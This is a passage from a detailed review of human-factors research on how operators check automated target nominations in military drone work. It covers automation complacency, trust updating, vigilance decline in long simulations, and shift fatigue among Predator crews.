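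These are small numbers, but they bear on how an army might audit its operators. An operator can open the radar and signals layers before approving a target without taking them in, so asking short questions about the evidence at random moments would be a better test than logging which layers were opened. The student task was also easier than target confirmation in one respect, because the readings unambiguously contradicted the wrong diagnosis, while a blurred image of a truck seldom contradicts a wrong identification so clearly.

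Students checked slightly less thoroughly when checking took more work. They opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when two were enough and 93.1% when they needed three or four, and they completed 91.1% of the steps when they also had to intervene in the system to tell two faults apart. Those whose aid would carry out the whole repair once they confirmed the diagnosis skipped the most in the hardest cases. They also decided faster, in about 21 seconds against 28 for students who had to do the repair themselves, but they accepted the wrong diagnosis no more often.

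An earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues, which Manzey and colleagues review, used essentially the same task with an aid that acted by itself unless the person vetoed it. People with this aid spent more time cross-checking than people who had to carry out the actions themselves. The veto period had a fixed length, so they gained nothing by deciding quickly. Manzey and colleagues caution that differences in time pressure and practice make the result hard to interpret. It still suggests that an approval button has a drawback, because the operator can finish sooner by checking less. A minimum viewing time before the button works would remove that incentive, but some targets would be lost.

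### Practice, warnings and a first visible failure

The second life-support experiment separated the effect of seeing an aid get many cases right from the effect of seeing it fail. Half of the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and half did not. Within each half, some then saw 5 correct diagnoses and others saw 20 before the wrong diagnosis used to test them. The researchers told everyone to expect five blocks, so that nobody knew when the session would end and extra effort near the end could not improve the results.

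| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Accepted it, no earlier failure | Accepted it, failure at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

A single early failure of the aid cut the share of students who accepted the wrong diagnosis from 20% to under 5%. Students who had seen the failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and they kept this up for the whole session.

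The number of correct diagnoses had no significant effect. Among students who had seen no failure, the final error was slightly less common after 20 correct cases than after 5, but a difference of three people out of 22 means little. This result conflicts with Bailey and Scerbo's finding that monitoring got worse with experience. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, which seems to describe the same two studies, reports that the decline continued for highly reliable systems and that people who expressed more trust in automation monitored it less well.

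Differences in length of exposure may explain the conflict. Bailey's second study ran over three sessions, while the students with the longest exposure in the life-support experiment used the aid for two hours on a single day. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually take months or years to develop outside the laboratory, far longer than either experiment lasted. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, since people's dependence on the aid fell in a two-hour drone simulation.

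In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid's wrong advice or to do nothing because it gave no prompt. Yet in the life-support experiment, seeing the aid fail once made a large difference to how people behaved. Seeing a failure may work better than instructions, which only tell people that an aid can fail. All the students in both experiments had heard that warning, and in the first experiment 43% still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

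Earlier experiments by Bahner and colleagues, from the same research group, support this. Between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, depending on the study, and people who had never met a failure in training checked less thoroughly. Training for target confirmation could include some false nominations and reveal each one straight after the trainee's decision. Whether the benefit lasts for weeks is unknown, because the longest follow-up in the life-support experiment was two hours.

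Another remedy is to hand the task back to the person occasionally. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which presents a computer simulation of the mental processes involved, describes this as a well-understood way of preventing complacency. At a targeting console, this might mean giving analysts some images without boxes to search themselves.

### A simple model of trust

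Manzey and colleagues describe trust as the result of two feedback loops. Each correct piece of advice raises trust and reduces checking, while each failure that the person notices lowers trust and increases checking. A short formula reproduces the basic pattern:

expected reliability = (1 + correct cases) / (2 + cases seen)

The formula above follows from assuming that the operator at first regards every reliability from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives more weight to the reliabilities that better fit the aid's record of hits and errors, and the formula is the weighted average. Before any cases, it gives 50%.

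| Cases seen, all correct | Expected reliability | After one error | Further correct cases needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85.7% | 75.0% | 6 |
| 20 | 95.5% | 91.3% | 21 |
| 200 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 201 |

An error lowers trust by 4 percentage points after 20 correct cases but by only half a point after 200. An operator who has watched the aid succeed for months would hardly notice the change in their own confidence. The expected error rate nearly doubles in both cases, however, from 4.5% to 8.7% after 20 correct cases and from 0.5% to 1.0% after 200. Anyone deciding whether to check should consider the expected error rate, but its increase is easy to miss when trust falls only from 99.5% to 99.0%.

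Trust ratings in the life-support experiment moved in the directions the formula predicts. Students rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each block and at the end. Trust rose over the first three blocks among students who saw 20 correct diagnoses in a row. Among those who saw a failure first, it fell sharply and then recovered slowly, and a second failure at the end lowered it less than the first had.

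The formula does not match the size of the changes in the students' trust. The students had already practised on several faults, which the aid always diagnosed correctly. If there were five of these, the formula starts at 85.7%. After 20 more correct diagnoses and one failure it rises to 92.9%, whereas the students' trust fell to slightly below its starting level. The formula also predicts that trust would return to its starting level six correct cases after a failure at the start, but Manzey and colleagues estimate that the students needed about 20.

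Both discrepancies disappear if each failure counts as about three errors. The exact weight would be five with three practice cases and two with nine. The fit is only rough because a rating of 8 out of 10 is not a probability of 80%, but it agrees with Manzey and colleagues' conclusion that failures affect trust more than successes do.

*Type of automation failure*, a 2004 thesis from Georgia Tech, found that people often think an aid is less reliable than it is. The formula predicts the same for a good aid that is new to the person, since it gives only 95.5% even after 20 correct cases out of 20. But the thesis also found that false alarms reduce trust more than misses do, while the formula treats all errors alike. A false nomination is a kind of false alarm, so an operator who notices some should quickly lose trust in the system.

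How much people trust an aid does not directly determine how much they check it. In the life-support experiment, the students who had seen an early failure gradually regained their trust in the aid but went on checking almost everything. A researcher relying only on a trust questionnaire might have wrongly concluded that the effect of the early failure had worn off.

### Errors that the operator never sees

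In the life-support simulation, a wrong repair left the warning light red, so the students learned of the error at once. Operators seldom get such clear feedback from a strike, because the video may show that a vehicle burned without showing who was using it. They often can't tell whether they were right to reject a nomination either, because a vehicle that nobody strikes can drive away.

Without feedback, an operator may count each approved nomination as a success for the aid and each rejected one as a failure. The formula then describes the operator's own decisions. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 nominations are false, so the true reliability is 95%.

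| Operator | Nominations rejected | Expected reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the watch, catching 80% and wrongly rejecting 10% | 135 | 86.4% |
| Later, catching 60% and wrongly rejecting 4% | 68 | 93.1% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 99.9% |
| Learns the truth about every case | (50 known errors) | 94.9% |

The most careful operator rates the aid lowest, partly because 95 of the 135 errors they attribute to it are their own mistakes. The operator who checks nothing is almost certain that the aid is right, and their estimate would stay at 99.9% even if the software deteriorated until 20% of its nominations were false.

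Reluctance to reject can therefore reinforce itself, much as in Gawron's vicious circle. Each approval makes the aid look better, which gives the operator less reason to examine the next nomination, which leads to another approval. In the life-support experiment the loop broke when the aid visibly failed, but it continues for an operator who neither checks nor hears what happened.

None of these experiments tests whether targeting operators count this way. A more careful operator might remember which nominations they never examined and leave them out of the count. Their trust would then stay where it was before they stopped checking, but it still could not fall, because an operator who neither examines a nomination nor learns its outcome cannot discover an error.

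This also limits what operators can learn from experience. The soldiers who told Probasco's team that the algorithm was getting worse in changing weather could see its mistakes and report them to developers. Months at a console should improve judgement only for people in a similar position. Planting false nominations and revealing them after the decision would give others some of the same information, but it would measure how well the operator checks, not how often the real software errs.

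### When checking less is rational

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki challenged the idea of complacency in 2000. Nobody can look at everything at once, they argued, so even a person who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. Missed failures are therefore not evidence of complacency. To establish complacency, researchers have to work out how often an ideal monitor would look at the aid and show that people look less often. If the aid rarely fails and other tasks need attention, the ideal monitor might hardly look at all.

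Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, modeled the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. They attached costs to each way of dividing attention and applied the model to previously reported data. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation had a more costly strategy than others, which fits the complacency account. But their strategy became more efficient over time, whereas complacent people should have got worse. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the participants' poor monitoring. This conclusion depends on the costs they chose, and a different set could make the best strategy depend on reliability.

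Under a simple rule, an operator should check a nomination when the chance of an error times the harm it would do exceeds the time spent checking, so the decision depends on the aid's reliability. If a check takes one minute of an analyst's time and 5% of nominations are false, checking is worthwhile as long as a wrongful approval is worse than losing 20 minutes. At an error rate of 0.5%, the threshold rises to 200 minutes. Almost everyone would consider a civilian's death worse than losing a few hours of staff time, so by this rule an operator should check every nomination, however good the software is.

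But commanders also worry about the targets they lose while someone checks. Suppose that a check catches 80% of false nominations but loses 15% of valid targets, because 5% escape during the delay and the operator wrongly rejects another 10%. For an error rate p, the check then pays when:

0.80 × p × (cost of a wrongful strike) > 0.15 × (1 − p) × (cost of a lost target)

With 5% of nominations false, the check is worthwhile if a wrongful strike is more than about 3.6 times as bad as a lost target. With 1% false the ratio is about 19, and with 0.1% false it is about 187. The early-watch operator from the earlier example behaved as if a wrongful approval were 12 times as bad as a lost target. Someone with those values should check carefully when more than about 1.5% of nominations are false, and could defend approving without a check when fewer are. Moray and Inagaki's objection is therefore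 strong for very reliable software used against moving targets, but much weaker for fixed targets such as buildings, where the only drawback of checking is the time it takes.

Several of the experimental results, however, are hard to explain as a sensible way to save effort. In the 1993 flight simulation, some of the constant group had a routine that missed nearly half of all malfunctions. If they neglected it as much as the rest of their group did, they can hardly have been responding sensibly to its reliability. The students who opened every reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis are even harder to explain this way, because someone trying to save effort would not have opened the readings at all.

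The rule also requires the operator to know the error rate, and an operator without feedback does not. In the example with 1,000 nominations, the operator who approves everything believes that about 0.1% are false, when the true figure is 5%. At 0.1%, the operator should check only if a wrongful strike is at least 187 times as bad as a lost target. At 5%, they should check if it is at least 3.6 times as bad. An operator who considered a wrongful strike 100 times as bad would therefore apply the rule correctly but decide not to check when they should.

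The average error rate can also mislead an operator who knows it. Software that is 99% reliable overall might be wrong one time in ten in fog, or in a town where the enemy uses the same trucks as civilians. The rule then supports more checking in those conditions and less elsewhere, which requires error rates by location and conditions.

Besides possibly preventing an error, a check provides information about the aid. Suppose an independent team examines a random 75 of the 1,000 nominations, catches 80% of the false ones and can confirm what it finds. If the true error rate is 5%, the team has a better than 95% chance of finding at least one error. One confirmed error would be enough to show an operator who expected one in 1,000 that something was wrong.

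## Simulations of target confirmation and drone supervision lasting two to four hours

A handful of military simulations come closer than other experiments to the job of confirming targets. In them, people work at a drone console for hours at a time, often with software that is sometimes wrong. The classic watch experiments give the watcher no aid, and most experiments with aids use cockpit instruments or life-support gauges.

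### Two hours of strike decisions

In the closest published test, from 2019, researchers from the University of Central Florida and the US Air Force Research Laboratory gave 131 psychology students charge of four simulated drones for two hours. As the drones passed their targets, images joined a queue on the screen. Each image in the weapon-release task showed two to seven tanks on a photograph of terrain. Friendly and enemy tanks differed slightly in dimensions and gun-barrel length. The aid put red boxes around the tanks it classed as enemy and recommended for or against authorising the strike. The student had 20 seconds to confirm the recommendation or click the other option.

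Sixty of these images arrived over the two hours, about one every two minutes. Students did a second task at the same pace, counting green diamonds among other green symbols on a map while the aid suggested the total. They also answered chat messages, clicked on unidentified aircraft and responded to warning lights. The researchers kept the load light, at about two events a minute in all, so that monotony would tire people.

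The aid was right 86.7% of the time for 67 of the students and 60% of the time for the other 64. Everyone first trained with the same aid for about an hour. The table gives the change in weapon-release accuracy since the first 15 minutes, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Minutes into the session | Aid right 86.7% of the time | Aid right 60% of the time |
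|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.79* | −0.29 |
| 30–45 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| 45–60 | −0.09 | −0.62* |
| 60–75 | −0.47* | −0.53* |
| 75–90 | −1.02* | −1.04* |
| 90–105 | −0.37 | −1.99* |
| 105–120 | +0.12 | +0.17 |

With the poorer aid, accuracy held steady for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered completely in the last 15 minutes. With the better aid, accuracy dipped early and then had a shorter slump between 60 and 90 minutes. On the easier counting task, accuracy fluctuated during the first hour and finished slightly above its starting level.

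Some of this variation may come from the images rather than the students. On the counting task, both groups did worse in the second and fourth blocks and better in the third, as they would if the second and fourth contained harder maps. The researchers acknowledge that the number of events and the aid's reliability varied a little from block to block. But harder images don't easily explain the worst quarter of an hour, when accuracy fell by two standard deviations with the poorer aid and by about a third of a standard deviation with the better one.

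The researchers note that the decline came later than in a typical watch experiment, where most of it happens in the first 20 to 30 minutes. They suggest that the light work slowly drained the students' mental capacity, so the harder task suffered only after about an hour, and that falling motivation worsened the decline. Students rated the workload at about 36 out of 100. Their engagement with the task, measured by questionnaire before and after, dropped by 1.3 standard deviations.

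They attributed the late recovery to an end spurt. The students could see on the map how close the drones were to the end of their routes, so they knew when the session was nearly over. Comparing only the first and last 15 minutes would have shown no decline. Sampling the final minutes of a real watch can mislead in the same way, since crews also know when their relief is due.

### Images that nobody opened

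The researchers also counted neglected cases, which were images that expired before a student selected them. Neglect rose after about 45 minutes on both tasks. It rose as much with the better aid as with the poorer one, whereas accuracy on the tank task fell further with the poorer aid. Late in a session, an operator can therefore fail in two separate ways, by misjudging cases and by not getting to them. Personality questionnaires that the students filled in beforehand predicted neither failure.

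The effect of leaving a case unopened depends on whether the system uses a veto rule or an approval rule. Suppose an operator catches 75% of the false nominations they examine and leaves 10% of all cases unopened. Under a veto rule, all the unopened false nominations go through along with a quarter of the rest, so 32.5% get past the operator, compared with 25% if every case were opened. Under an approval rule, the unopened cases lapse, and any real targets among them are lost.

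### Dependence fell, and what that does to the catch rate

On the tank task, students depended less on both aids as the two hours went on, and the drop was larger with the poorer one. The researchers had predicted the opposite, expecting tired students to save effort by relying on the aid. Students confirmed more recommendations than were correct early on, but fewer by the end. The counting task showed no clear trend.

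The researchers' explanation is that judging the aid takes effort, so tired people stop consulting it and rely on their own look at the picture, even though this makes their decisions worse. Learning explains the result just as well. A student who has watched the aid mark friendly tanks for an hour has good reason to trust it less, and in this experiment experience with the aid increased along with time on task. The state questionnaires don't favour the fatigue explanation, since neither low engagement nor distress predicted how much students depended on the aid in the second hour.

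Lower accuracy and lower dependence sound like a loss of scrutiny, but together they imply something more specific. Let p be the share of recommendations that are right, A the operator's accuracy and D their dependence. H and F are again the catch rate and the false rejection rate, counted here over wrong and right recommendations respectively. The operator decides correctly by confirming a right recommendation or overruling a wrong one, and counts as depending on the aid whenever they confirm:

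A = p(1 − F) + (1 − p)H

D = p(1 − F) + (1 − p)(1 − H)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes F, and adding them removes H:

H = ½ + (A − D) / 2(1 − p)

F = (1 + p − A − D) / 2p

If accuracy (A) and dependence (D) both fall while p stays the same, F must rise. H falls only if A drops by more than D does. The invented figures below show three ways to lose ten points of accuracy with an aid that is right 60% of the time.

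| | Accuracy | Dependence | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the session | 80% | 60% | 75% | 17% |
| Later, dependence down ten points | 70% | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| Later, dependence down four points | 70% | 56% | 67.5% | 28% |
| Later, dependence up ten points | 70% | 70% | 50% | 17% |

Automation complacency, in the last row, is the only one of the three in which the operator makes no additional false rejections. The students moved toward the other two. In the final block their accuracy was back at its starting level but they depended less on the aid, which implies that they caught a larger share of its errors than at the start and also overruled more of its correct advice. In signal detection terms, their response criterion had dropped, whereas watchers in the laboratory usually become more reluctant to report a signal.

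This inference assumes that the aid was equally reliable in the first and last blocks, which was only roughly true. It also treats all overruling alike, but the aid sometimes recommended holding fire, and a student who overruled that was authorising a strike. So a fall in dependence does not by itself mean fewer wrongful strikes.

The experiment provides little evidence about individual operators. Each student saw seven to nine tank images per block. The poorer aid gave wrong advice on about three of them, and the better aid on about one. Over the whole session, the better aid made only about eight errors per person. The participants were also students earning course credit, and nobody had yet fielded a system that let one person control several drones in this way.

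### Soldiers watching a map

Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020) at the US Army's aeromedical laboratory tested 22 soldiers, not necessarily drone operators, in a full drone simulator for *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations* (UAS means unmanned aerial systems, or drones). The soldiers watched a map of friendly and hostile symbols without any aid, pressing one key when a symbol changed and another when a hostile one appeared. Each soldier did two hours at four events a minute and two hours at 19, with a 15-minute break between them, and the order varied from person to person.

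At the slow rate, soldiers answered about 92% of events correctly in the first 15 minutes, 88% in the next 15 and roughly 80% after that. With about 60 events in each 15-minute block, errors rose from around five per block to twelve. At the fast rate, accuracy averaged about 91% over the two hours, with no significant decline.

The statistics are too weak to conclude that busy soldiers stay accurate while idle ones decline. The analysis covering both rates produced no significant results. When the researchers analysed each rate separately, the decline at the slow rate was borderline (p = 0.05). Even a significant result at one rate and a non-significant one at the other would not show that the rates differ. When the same soldiers returned for a second day, accuracy at the fast rate fell (p = 0.047). It was highest in the first 15 minutes and lower between minutes 30 and 105.

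Response times give firmer evidence of a decline. Averaged over both rates, soldiers took 1.04 seconds to respond in the first block, 1.21 in the second and 1.28 in the third, and then levelled off. It is unclear which rate produced slower responses, because the report's text identifies the slow rate but the averages printed beside it are higher for the fast one.

On the second day the researchers tried two countermeasures. One group also had to keep the drone's camera on a target, another wore a visor that shone bright blue-green light into their eyes for five minutes before each two-hour stretch, and a control group did neither. Accuracy in the light group seemed to recover in the second hour, and the camera group's accuracy improved in the last 15 minutes, but none of the individual comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Covid delays had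 left two groups with five soldiers each and the third with ten. One alert soldier could shift the average of a group of five by several points, and Kelley and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

The fast rate is close to what one person would face if they made all of the 1,000 decisions an hour that army leaders hope for. But these soldiers took just over a second to recognise a symbol and press a key, and a targeting decision that required no more than that would hardly count as a check.

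### Four hours with almost nothing to do

An operator may also wait a long time for anything to judge. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013), people supervised several unmanned vehicles for four hours and had to act only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. An automated planner, which was sometimes wrong, scheduled the vehicles. Participants were distracted almost half the time and became less able to keep their attention on the screen over the four hours.

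Some participants performed surprisingly well despite being distracted. The best performer gave the screen at least partial attention for most of the session. The second-best was distracted for almost a third of the session but scored only 1% lower, because he switched back just often enough to help the automation when necessary. Four of the top five were distracted more than a third of the time.

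However, the score in such a game depends on finding and destroying targets quickly, and a person who looks up every few minutes can do that well enough. That person would miss a false nomination with a 20-second window while looking at something else, so switching attention is a good strategy only when events last until the operator looks back.

Hart's thesis from the same laboratory, *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control of networked unmanned vehicles*, also recorded a fall in attention from hour to hour and found that a low workload did not necessarily mean worse performance. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, then tried to encourage the successful switching habit with a console that chimed like a doorbell, more often at some times than at others, to prompt people to look back at the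 screen. Nine MIT students each completed one four-hour session with the chimes and one without. They could use laptops and phones, eat, and talk to each other.

The chimes did not significantly change scores or attention, and some students found them confusing because they were already looking at the screen. They may have helped one participant, who was also the most distracted. The students needed little prompting, since they were distracted only 12% of the time, compared with about 44% in Hart's experiment. Mkrtchyan and colleagues link the difference to the students' unusually low scores on a questionnaire about proneness to boredom. Money may also have contributed, since each student earned $400 and the top scorer stood to win a $250 gift card. Distraction varied almost fourfold between two small groups doing nearly the same job, so any single figure for an operator's attention over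 four hours is hard to trust.

The drop in attention between the two sessions matters more for trust drift. Students gave the screen their full attention about 70% of the time in the first session, inferred from the 64% average over both, and 58% in the second. Several said in interviews that they now knew the interface and could feel satisfied with the mission while watching the screen less. The students' scores did not change significantly. The trust loop predicts this pattern for an aid whose failures seldom show, and it appeared after one day of practice.

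### Whether acting on a detection helps

In an earlier drone experiment in 2005, Gunn and colleagues had people watch for threat warnings during a simulated target-acquisition task of about 32 minutes, and their detection declined over time. In a 2007 follow-up, Parsons and colleagues let participants destroy the threat with the mouse after detecting it, and the decline disappeared.

Taken alone, the second result is good news for confirming operators, whose detections always lead to an action. But the Florida students also acted on every tank image, by authorising or refusing a strike, and their accuracy still fell after an hour. Having an action to take may delay the decline without preventing it. The actions also differed. Parsons's participants removed a threat to their own aircraft, which gave them an immediate stake in noticing it, while the students pressed one of two buttons and moved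 on to the next image. Confirming a nomination at a headquarters is more like the tank task, particularly when somebody else fires and the operator never learns the result.

### Army tests of trust in an aid

The army laboratory's later work used trained operators but shorter sessions. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues tested 22 qualified drone operators with an average of six years' experience. Each flew a 60-minute simulated mission, searching a busy civilian area for a high-value target. Meanwhile, a new target identification system raised alerts about enemy armoured vehicles, and the operator had to confirm or deny each one before it vanished from the screen. The share of false alerts was 10% for half of the operators and 30% for the rest.

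This simulation has the most realistic task and participants, but its results cover trust ratings, not how many false alerts the operators let through. Two standard trust questionnaires found no difference between operators with the better system and those with the worse one. The researchers had planned for 34 participants and a large effect, but they had fewer participants and found no large effect. On individual questions, however, operators with the better system rated it as more consistent and were more inclined to believe it over themselves when they were uncertain.

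Most of the operators began at around six in the evening, after a duty day of more than twelve hours that had started with physical training at 5:30. The researchers grouped them by how tired they said they felt. Trust in the better system exceeded trust in the worse one by 0.41 points in the least tired group, 1.38 in the middle group and 5.02 in the most tired. Wilson and colleagues conclude that tired operators base their trust more on a system's track record, trusting a good one more and a poor one less. They cite an earlier experiment in which sleep-deprived people became more sensitive to an aid's failures.

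That conclusion rests on 22 operators spread over three levels of tiredness and two systems, an average of fewer than four per combination. Nobody took part rested, because the operators had one free day a week and none would give it up. Trust is also only one of the things that lead people to depend on automation. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested 17 army aviators who handled four flight tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. Neither their stated trust nor the automation's reliability predicted how much they used it. They were more likely to accept the system's prompts to switch it on when they felt under heavier workload. Each trial lasted only five minutes, which gives a person little chance to learn that an aid is wrong 30% of the time.

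*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two earlier army experiments in which people supervised a three-vehicle convoy while a software agent suggested route changes, some of them wrong. When participants knew only about their current route, seeing the agent's reasons made them less likely to accept bad suggestions, but further information that left the situation ambiguous undid this benefit. When they also had information about the alternative route, the agent's reasons made little difference. A targeting console that explains each nomination might therefore improve scrutiny most when the operator has little other evidence. Wright and colleagues did not examine whether the effect lasts through a long session.

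### Onset, workload and the direction of trust

In these simulations, performance declined at some point in a long session, but the timing varied. The accuracy of the soldiers at the slow rate fell in the second 15 minutes and reached its lowest level by the third. Gunn's participants declined within about half an hour. The Florida students with the poorer aid held steady for 45 minutes, possibly because they kept switching between seven kinds of work while the soldiers did only one.

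The Florida experiment was also less sensitive to small losses in accuracy. The 64 students with the poorer aid together made about 500 tank decisions per block. If they were right about 80% of the time, chance alone would move the difference between two blocks by around 2.5 points. A four-point loss like the soldiers' first one could easily have gone unnoticed, while a twelve-point loss would have stood out. So the students probably avoided the collapse the soldiers suffered by the 45th minute, but they may have begun to slip earlier than the results suggest.

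The evidence on workload is mixed. In the laboratory, a faster stream of events usually makes sensitivity fall further. The soldiers' results hinted at the reverse in their first session, but much less so in their second. In Florida, the poorer aid deepened the decline and raised the students' workload ratings from 32 to 40 out of 100, which is still modest. Participants neglected more images and used the aid less in an earlier version of the same simulation, which Lin and colleagues had designed to overload them. Because neglect and underuse appear both when people have too much to do and when they have been bored for an hour, a crew planner can't fix them simply by adding or removing work.

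The studies differ most in how operators' trust changed over time. The Florida students confirmed less and less of the aid's advice, the MIT students watched their automation less on the second day, and the tired operators at the army laboratory seem to have moved towards the level of trust the system deserved. The visibility of the errors could explain all three results. The Florida aid was wrong in at least one case in eight, on images where a careful student could see the mistake. The MIT planner's faults were harder to see, and the mission went well enough despite them. If this explanation is right, operators who confirm targets using software that is wrong one time in fifty, and who seldom learn how a strike turned out, should come to watch it less, as the MIT students did.

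Nobody has tested that in a simulation of this length. If the aid in the Florida study had been wrong 2% of the time, each student would have seen about one wrong recommendation in two hours, and all 131 students together would have seen about 20 in each 15-minute block. If the students' true catch rate was 75%, the rate measured in one block could have fallen anywhere between about 55% and 95% by chance alone.

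## Military crews on duty: fatigue studies, surveys and reports from combat

No session in the simulations described so far lasted longer than four hours, and many of the participants were students. Fatigue researchers have also tested drone crews flying real missions over Iraq and Afghanistan, on full shifts around the clock. They tested the crews' alertness, so the results are evidence about fatigue but not about how crews handle a machine's nominations or how much they trust them.

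### Predator crews before and after a shift

In *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations* (2006), Thompson, Lopez and colleagues followed 28 people who worked on Predator drones at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada: 12 pilots, 13 sensor operators and three intelligence staff. (Some later papers cite the report under a co-author's name, Tvaryanas.) The day shift ran from 6:30 to 15:00, the evening shift from 14:30 to 23:00 and the night shift from 22:30 to 7:00. Pilots and intelligence staff changed shifts every one to two weeks, and sensor operators every three months.

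The main test was the psychomotor vigilance task, a standard measure of sleepiness. A number lights up on a small box at random intervals of one to ten seconds, and the person presses a button as fast as possible. Each person did this for ten minutes before a shift and again after it. They also did mental arithmetic, and the pilots flew a short manoeuvre in a simulator.

| Measure | Change over the shift |
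|---|---|
| Average response time | 10.9% slower |
| Fastest tenth of responses | 7.1% slower |
| Slowest tenth of responses | 17.8% slower |
| Lapses (responses slower than half a second) | No significant change |
| Correct sums per minute | 5.1% fewer |
| Accuracy on the sums | No significant change |
| Pilots' airspeed errors | 185% larger |
| Pilots' altitude errors | 16% smaller |

Thompson and colleagues attribute the slower responses to more frequent lapses. Their results point to a general slowing instead, because even the fastest responses became slower while the number of lapses did not change significantly. With 28 people, though, the test could easily have missed a modest increase in lapses.

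The time of day made a large difference. Thompson and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts a person's response time after a shift from their response time before it and the shift they worked. For someone who starts at 250 milliseconds, it predicts 255 after a day shift (2% slower) and 295 after a night shift (18% slower). The equation puts the evening shift halfway between, but only because of how the researchers coded the shifts. The evening crews had the fewest lapses by the end.

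A delay of 45 milliseconds hardly matters to someone with 20 seconds to judge an image. Lapses would matter much more, but a ten-minute test is a poor way to detect them, because pressing a button every few seconds is less monotonous than watching video for hours. Two-thirds of the crew members rated their work at least moderately boring, including 92% of the pilots. Those who found it more boring responded more slowly, but they were already slower before the shift and did not slow down more during it.

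The shift-length figures also depend on when people took the test. Crew members took the postshift test whenever they could get away, and the researchers found that the time between the two tests didn't predict the result. They infer that most of the decline came early in the shift. Checking this directly would take repeated tests during the shift, because the study tested people only once at each end.

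### The cost of changing operators

More frequent crew changes could help if the decline does come early, but handovers cause errors too. Thompson and colleagues describe a 1959 experiment in which air traffic controllers did much worse in their first five minutes after taking over. In a 1999 study of real controllers' errors, the first 15 minutes on position had the most errors, and nearly half of all errors occurred in the first 30.

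Those counts exaggerate the danger unless we know how long controllers usually sit. If most stints last about an hour, half of all working time falls in the first 30 minutes, and so would half of the errors by chance. The five-minute result does not have this problem because the researchers measured performance directly. Army drone operators in another study said they preferred long stints because these gave them a better grasp of what was happening on the ground.

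An operator who has just taken over confirming targets may not know which vehicles the previous operator ruled out, or that the software has been mislabelling tractors all morning. Swapping operators every 20 minutes would keep them fresh but lose this knowledge three times an hour.

### Night work and lost sleep

A short rest can reverse the decline in performance from time on task, but not the effects of night work or lost sleep. On night work, the body clock lowers alertness in the early hours, even in someone who has slept well. Lost sleep accumulates from day to day, and only more sleep makes up for it.

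*The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues, 2003) reports a controlled laboratory experiment with 48 healthy adults. Some spent eight, six or four hours a night in bed for two weeks, and others went without sleep for three nights. Lapses on the psychomotor vigilance task rose day after day in the six-hour and four-hour groups. By the end, people on six hours or less had performance losses equivalent to as much as two nights without sleep. Lapses grew almost in proportion to each person's total time awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day.

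People on short sleep did not notice how impaired they were. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose at first, then barely changed while their performance kept getting worse. A tired operator may therefore honestly but wrongly tell a supervisor that they can carry on.

The result allows a rough estimate of how a run of shifts might affect a Predator crew. Crews in a later survey of the same squadron reported sleeping 6.4 hours a day on average, which leaves 17.6 hours awake, or about 1.8 more than the threshold. Over six working days in a row, that adds up to almost 11 excess hours, compared with about 13 for people sleeping six hours a night. By the end of such a run, these crews may have been nearly as impaired as the laboratory's six-hour group was after six days. But people often misjudge how long they sleep, and nobody tested these crews at the end of a run.

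The evidence that the 2005 crews were short of sleep is weaker than it looks. The crews averaged 7.2 hours of sleep a day in their diaries, and wrist monitors recorded 7.1 hours for the 19 people with usable data. Thompson and colleagues adjusted the diary figures for quality by counting an hour of "poor" sleep as 20 minutes and an hour of "moderate" sleep as 40, which lowered the averages to between 4.4 and 5.6 hours. Those weights are arbitrary, so the adjusted figures can't be compared with the laboratory groups. At the start of their shifts, the crews also responded as fast on the vigilance task as a comparison group of rested pilots.

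The evidence on night work is more consistent. In a longer drone simulation, Barnes and Matz (1998, *Crew Simulations for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Applications*) had four two-person crews each fly three missions of eight to ten hours. Performance did not decline over the mission or from one mission day to the next, but there were signs of problems at night. Thompson and colleagues describe the findings more strongly, saying that long flights significantly worsened target detection and recognition at night while shorter ones did not. Four crews are too few to establish the size of the effect. Still, the result is consistent with the 2% and 18% above, and with the finding that NORAD operators missed more simulated aircraft only on the midnight shift.

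An army that wants to know how well its operators catch false nominations should therefore test them at four in the morning, near the end of a run of night shifts, because crews on duty have done worst at such hours.

### Surveys of drone crews

After the 2005 tests, the Predator squadron changed its schedule. Pilots had rotated shifts weekly and sensor operators every three months, but now everyone rotated monthly and worked six days on and three off. Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues (2008), in *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System*, surveyed 66 of the pilots and sensor operators in December 2006 and found no reduction in fatigue. *Fatigue in pilots of remotely piloted aircraft before and after shift work* (2009), a journal article, appears to describe the same survey.

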